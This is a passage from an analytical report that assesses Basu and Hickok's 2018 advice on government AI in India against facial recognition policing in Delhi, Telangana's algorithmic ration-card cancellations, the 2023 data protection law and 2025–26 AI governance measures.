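Those mistakes can do serious harm. After the 2020 Delhi riots, in which 40 of the 53 dead were Muslim, face recognition led to 137 arrests within about a year, according to The Caravan's *Dangers of facial recognition technology in Indian policing*. The Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), an investigation with the news site The Wire, found that police had arrested people on a face match alone, without solid supporting evidence. One man spent more than four and a half years in custody.

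Basu and Hickok would have had a better chance of anticipating this if they had said more about religion and caste. Their example of biased policing comes from poor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods in the United States. When they discuss bias, they list caste and religion among the forbidden grounds for discrimination but don't explain how a program might come to discriminate on either.

For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalised communities or on social justice, and reviewed Indian policies and uses of algorithms. They found that surnames, occupations and spending on beef or pork can reveal caste or religion, so deleting the "caste" column from a dataset doesn't remove all information about caste. American fairness methods may also fail in India. Many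 Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses, for example, so a postcode may reveal less about its residents than it does in a segregated American city.

They also question the assumption, which Basu and Hickok never examine, that each record in a database matches one person. Women borrow phones, men answer surveys for their wives, and migrant workers have no fixed address. Half the population was not online. Bismillah Bee's case was a failure of this kind, and a fairness test that compared error rates between castes might have missed it.

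Sambasivan and colleagues relied on interviews and did not measure any system's error rates, so their work can show how discrimination might happen but not how often. The interviews do help assess officials' defence of face recognition in Delhi in 2020, that the software "does not see faith". That defence answers only a charge of direct discrimination. The police compare faces with photographs taken under a law on identifying prisoners, according to The Hindu's *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology*. Muslims were 14% of India's population in 2015 but 20% of prisoners awaiting trial, and Dalits and Adivasis (the lowest-ranked castes and indigenous tribes) were 25% of the population but 34% of those prisoners. If the police photographs are skewed in the same way, a program that has no information about religion or caste will still pick out too many people from these groups.

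### Privacy

Surveillance can change how people behave even if the police never act on it. Someone who expects a camera to identify her at a lawful protest may stay at home. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it is why Basu and Hickok treat surveillance as a threat to free speech as well as to privacy. They also point to the "mosaic theory" in American law, which holds that gathering many harmless facts about someone can add up to a serious intrusion. In *United States v. Jones*, where the police had tracked a suspect for 28 days, five judges accepted that long-term monitoring of a person's public movements might count as a search.

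Indian courts can test such intrusions under the Supreme Court's *Puttaswamy* judgment. According to Basu and Hickok, a measure that limits privacy must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate state aim, and be proportionate, with a rational connection between the aim and the means. Courts have to apply these tests to each use of a technology, and the same software may pass for one purpose and fail for another.

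In Delhi, the High Court approved face recognition for finding missing children, which is plainly a legitimate aim. But the Carnegie Endowment found that its later use at peaceful protests had no legal oversight. That later use seems to fail the first test, which comes before proportionality.

The police have since gone much further. In July 2026 they used live face recognition at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site, and identified more than 2,500 people with criminal records, according to OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026). In September, OECD's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026) reported that the system had placed at least 25 people at the protests who were in jail at the time. Both reports are AI-generated summaries, so their details should be treated with some caution.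 If those 25 were among the 2,500, at least about 1% of the identifications were wrong. The true rate could be higher, because prison records can expose a false match only when the person identified was in prison at the time.

None of this measures how many people stayed away. A chilling effect is hard to prove because it consists of things people don't do. The clearest Indian evidence comes from the workplace. Sambasivan and colleagues describe Dalit sanitation workers in cities such as Nagpur whose trackers contained a camera, a microphone and GPS. Some women avoided toilets and private conversations, and waited for the battery to die before they went home.

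Samagra Vedika combines denial of services with profiling, another danger that Basu and Hickok name. It began in 2016 as a tool for Hyderabad's police to profile people of interest, and the state started using it to check ration cards that year. Masood's lawyer told the Supreme Court that cancelling cards by algorithm violated *Puttaswamy*, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*. The judges' order for field checks gave some families their rations back, but it didn't stop the state from using the profiles.

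## What did the authors advise, and how far has India followed it?

In their 2018 report, Basu and Hickok mainly recommend stricter rules for some government uses of AI than for others. They give three criteria for judging a use, then a set of checks mostly borrowed from British and American researchers. They call the recommendations "high level" and say each needs more research.

India now has a data protection statute and official AI guidelines, but no general law on AI. The authors wanted the strictest controls on police software, but the police have some of the lightest duties under the statute.

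### Stricter rules for riskier uses

Basu and Hickok would look at whether a system models human behaviour, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether its main users are state agents such as police officers. They discuss the first three of the four uses compared below, but not the welfare score, to which this report applies their criteria.

| Use | Models human behaviour? | Harm from a mistake | Main user |
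|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Yes | Severe, such as a wrongful arrest | Police officer |
| A pupil's learning path | Yes | Usually modest and easy to correct | Teacher or pupil |
| A farmer's weather alert | No | Usually small, though it could cost a crop | Farmer |
| Welfare eligibility score | Not necessarily | Severe, such as loss of food | Welfare official |

For predictive policing, the authors want a person to monitor the software continuously and always make the final decision. They would let software do much more of the work on weather alerts. They treat the learning path as fairly low-risk even though it models a pupil's behaviour, which suggests that they care more about harm. However, they never explain how to weigh the criteria against each other.

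In their conclusion, Basu and Hickok urge "great caution" about technology that predicts behaviour or replaces human discretion, and say the government should encourage "descriptive technology". Telangana's Samagra Vedika, which is used in welfare, matches records and doesn't predict what anybody will do. If it wrongly reports that a widow's family owns a car, a state government could still plausibly argue that it belongs in the lenient category, because it is descriptive and officials could formally overrule it. It would be safer to apply the strictest rules to any system that risks severe harm, even if it is descriptive and officials can overrule it.

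The advice on funding has a similar weakness. Basu and Hickok suggest funding AI in education, agriculture, health care and service delivery before predictive policing and defence, partly because they expect "fewer irreversible ethical and legal concerns" there. That seems right for crop advice but wrong for food rations, since a family can't get back the meals it missed. Their other reason is better: private developers will go after lucrative projects, so tools for poor people probably need public money.

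### Checks before and during use

Two of the proposals come from Marion Oswald and colleagues, who in 2018 wrote about a program that police in Durham, England, used to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. One is a checklist called ALGO-CARE, which Basu and Hickok extend from policing to government in general:

- **Advisory:** the software must not replace human discretion.
- **Lawful:** its purpose, its effect on individuals and its use of data must be necessary and proportionate, and it should use as little data as possible.
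- **Granularity:** its users must consider what the data mean, what is missing and what could go wrong when they combine sources.
- **Ownership:** a company may own the code, but an outside expert must be able to investigate it for a court case. Basu and Hickok would prefer open-source code as the default in government.
- **Challengeable:** people must be able to contest the results.
- **Accuracy:** the design must include checks for accuracy.
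- **Responsible:** the designers must consider wider ethical principles and human dignity.
- **Explainable:** people must be able to interpret how the software works.

Some of these items are much more useful than others. If Telangana had put the ownership rule in its contract, the state would have found it harder to cite the developer's rights when it refused to release the code. The accuracy item sets no maximum error rate, so a department could call a program 95% accurate even if it rejected a million families and 50,000 of those rejections were wrong. The authors also don't specify who completes the checklist or what happens when a system fails an item.

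They want government databases to represent the whole population, including people officials have "disregarded", and they want training for the local staff who enter the records. This is good advice for a speech program that has to understand every accent. But it conflicts with using as little data as possible, and a poor family may gain nothing from a fuller entry in a database that officials use to cancel benefits. The Centre for Internet and Society's Policy Agenda, by Sinha, Hickok and Basu, handles the problem a little better. It puts accuracy before quantity and warns against relying on centralised data stores.

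The other proposal from Oswald and colleagues is "experimental proportionality". Courts normally judge whether a measure is proportionate by weighing its effects, but nobody knows the effects of a new system yet. The proposal deals with this in stages:

1. The public body shows that the system has a legitimate aim and that there is at least a theoretical reason to expect it to work.
2. The court gives the body the benefit of the doubt and lets the system run.
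3. The court holds another hearing within a fixed time, when there is data on what the system has done.
4. It then decides on the evidence whether the system is proportionate.

This has an advantage over a single hearing, in which a judge would have to either ban an untested tool or approve it indefinitely. But mistakes made during the experiment can harm people. Basu and Hickok also call for "pre-emptive evaluation" of technology that could violate constitutional rights, and they don't reconcile the two ideas.

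The return hearing might also come very late. The authors warn that India has a vast backlog of cases, and that by the time a court rules, the technology may have changed and be causing new harms. In Telangana, six years passed between the first cancelled ration cards and the Supreme Court's order for field checks.

A department could avoid much of this by testing the software without acting on its results. For example, it could let the program mark families as ineligible, keep paying them, and send staff to check a sample. The Policy Agenda discusses a similar idea, regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings with relaxed rules where developers test a product thoroughly before launching it to the public. Experimental proportionality would then make most sense for mistakes that the state can reverse.

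For assessment outside the courts, Basu and Hickok draw on a five-part algorithmic impact assessment from the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York. The department assesses its own system, outside researchers from several disciplines review it, and the department notifies the public about both reviews. It then invites comments and pays special attention to vulnerable communities that may not be able to speak up in a public process.

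The fifth part would matter a lot in India. A notice on a ministry's website is unlikely to reach a garlic peeler in Hyderabad, so someone would have to go and ask people like her. Outside review is probably the best protection against a department that has already decided to buy the software. But the authors acknowledge that assessment is harder when private developers are involved, and they don't say whether a bad assessment would stop a project.

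They also suggest a standing committee to evaluate public-sector algorithms continuously, though they knew of no precedent for one. They leave open its membership, its powers and its access to proprietary code. They concede that too much review could bring back the bureaucracy that AI was supposed to reduce. Their three criteria offer a way to avoid this, because the committee could review police and welfare systems and skip weather alerts.

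### Constitutional tests, explanations and contracts

Basu and Hickok want officials to test each use of AI against principles that Indian courts have already developed. These include the requirement of a fair, just and reasonable procedure and the classification test for equality. Under that test, when the state sorts people into groups, it must be able to identify an intelligible difference between them, and that difference must be rationally connected to the state's aim.

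A state might deny subsidised food to families that own a car. Car ownership is an intelligible difference, and it has some connection to the aim of feeding the poor. If a learning system sorts families into clusters and nobody can explain what the members have in common, the state may fail the first step of the test, which is to show an intelligible difference. That would be a strong argument against black-box software in welfare.

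The test helps less when the rule is sound but the software applies it to the wrong person, as happened in Telangana. A court would have to treat that error as an unfair procedure.

For uses that restrict free speech, the authors add the tests courts apply under Article 19(2), which allows reasonable restrictions. The restriction must be closely tied to its purpose and not excessive. For instance, police who scan a protest for one wanted suspect would have trouble justifying a permanent record of everyone who came.

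People can't use any of these tests without knowing why a decision went against them. Basu and Hickok argue that the state can explain a decision without disclosing all the code, and they draw on two ideas from the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez, the lawyer Mason Kortz and colleagues. A developer can find which inputs most affected a result. The developer can also change a factor and see whether the result changes, which produces a counterfactual explanation such as "you would have qualified if the records had not shown a car in your husband's name".

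With an explanation like that, a family would know which fact to dispute. Researchers would still need access to the system or its results to count such errors. Lawyers disagree about whether European data protection law creates a "right to explanation". The authors think the label matters less than whether someone can challenge a decision.

They want each area of government to use standard contract terms that give every private developer the same basic duties of transparency and accountability and require continuous evaluation by experts. They also say the government needs a liability regime for developers, but don't describe one.

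Basu and Hickok also worry about NITI Aayog's proposal to make India a "garage" where companies develop AI for emerging economies. Companies could test products that violate Indians' rights and then leave. They suggest requiring a clear benefit for India, and requiring data to be processed within the country so that developers stay accountable. In the Policy Agenda, they and Sinha caution that building up storage capacity in India should not necessarily mean legally requiring data to stay there. The two positions are compatible if local processing is a term of public contracts rather than a rule for every company.

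On redress, they want judges to learn how the technology works and consult experts. They also want alternatives to court, because of the backlog.

### What the data protection law requires

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and the government issued rules under it in November 2025. Under those rules, most of the duties begin after eighteen months, in May 2027.

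The Act's protections for welfare recipients are mixed. A public body can use personal data to provide a subsidy or other benefit if the person has previously agreed to this use, or if the data is already in a state database that the central government has approved for this purpose. The body must use only the data it needs, make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate, and give people a contact who can answer questions. Those duties could help someone whom the software has confused with a car owner. But the Act's rights to see and correct personal data apply to processing based on consent, so a family whose details came from another state database may not have those rights.

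Police have far fewer duties because Section 17 exempts the processing of data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences from most of the Act, including the duty of accuracy and the rights of access and correction. They must still keep the data secure. The central government can also exempt whole state agencies from the Act for reasons such as national security and public order.

There is a good reason for some of this. A suspect who could see and delete an active investigation file might well escape. But that justifies delaying access in particular cases, and it is a poor reason to drop the duty of accuracy, since police also lose when their software points to the wrong person. The result is roughly the reverse of what Basu and Hickok recommended. (The Constitution still applies, so a citizen can challenge a police system under the *Puttaswamy* tests even where the Act doesn't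 help.)

The Act also changed the Right to Information Act so that officials can withhold any personal information. Before, they had to consider whether it related to a public activity. A general public-interest exception remains, but journalists may find it harder to get the names they need to trace people an algorithm wrongly rejected.

### Guidelines, contracts and the case for light regulation

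The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. It intended them to both regulate and promote AI, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *India's Emerging Framework for AI Regulation* (2025), a summary by an exam-coaching company. The ministry decided against a separate AI law for now and relied on existing statutes and voluntary measures. Its principles include fairness, accountability and "innovation over restraint".

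The 2018 advice compares with current policy as follows:

- **Impact assessment.** Under the data protection rules, organisations that the central government designates as "significant" must assess and audit their data processing every year and check that their algorithms don't endanger people's rights. The government could designate a public body. But the rules don't provide for public notice or comment, which are central to the AI Now model.
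- **A review committee.** In 2026 the ministry set up the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy among ministries and regulators, as Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reported. That is a different job from continuously evaluating individual systems.
- **Human control and explanation.** The guidelines support human oversight and systems that people can understand. They are voluntary, and the data protection law gives nobody a right to an explanation of an automated decision.
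- **Redress.** People will be able to complain to a new Data Protection Board, which can send a dispute to mediation. This is close to the alternative to court that Basu and Hickok wanted, but the board can't award compensation to the person harmed, and the police exemption removes the right to a grievance procedure.
- **Funding order.** A government panel of AI suppliers is meant to serve health care, education, agriculture, taxation and public administration, among other areas. That list fits the authors' preference for social services, but it doesn't show how much money each area will get or how that compares with policing and defence.

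Even where Indian policy matches the advice, the 2018 report may not have influenced it. Accountability, bias, privacy and explanation were already common themes in national AI strategies when the Policy Agenda came out.

In 2026 the government has moved furthest on contracts. In July the ministry chose six firms from nearly 80 bidders to supply AI to central and state bodies, according to ANI's *MeitY Empowers 6 Firms for Government AI Mission* (2026). One of them, Innefu Labs, was among the developers in the 2018 survey. Ministries can hire these firms directly for two years, with a possible third year, instead of issuing a tender for each project.

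In October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further and said only companies on an approved list could bid for government AI projects. He presented this as a way to make sure departments use AI safely and within set limits.

An approved list could make the authors' standard contract much easier to introduce, because the government could require every supplier to accept the same terms at once. ANI's report mentions no requirements for transparency or outside evaluation, though the agreements may contain some. Direct hiring also reduces accountability, because public tenders are one of the few ways outsiders learn what a police force or ministry plans to buy and how it expects the system to work.

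Vaishnaw argues for light regulation on the grounds that a law alone can't regulate AI. The minister wants a "techno-legal" approach that combines legal rules with technical solutions, with industry doing most of the regulating. This argument has some merit, because a detailed statute can go out of date quickly, and a legal ban on biased software achieves little if nobody can detect the bias. Heavy rules could also burden a start-up that sends weather alerts as much as one that identifies suspects. Basu and Hickok reject uniform regulation for a similar reason.

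But this argument is mainly about companies that develop and sell AI. A customer who dislikes a company's chatbot can often use another, but a family can't choose a different state to issue its ration card. Industry also can't decide when the police may scan a crowd. India could leave most private developers alone and still require a public assessment before a police force or welfare department uses their products.

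The government has not yet published its plans for new AI rules. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days as the basis for regulation. The paper was still unpublished on 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation for the delay.
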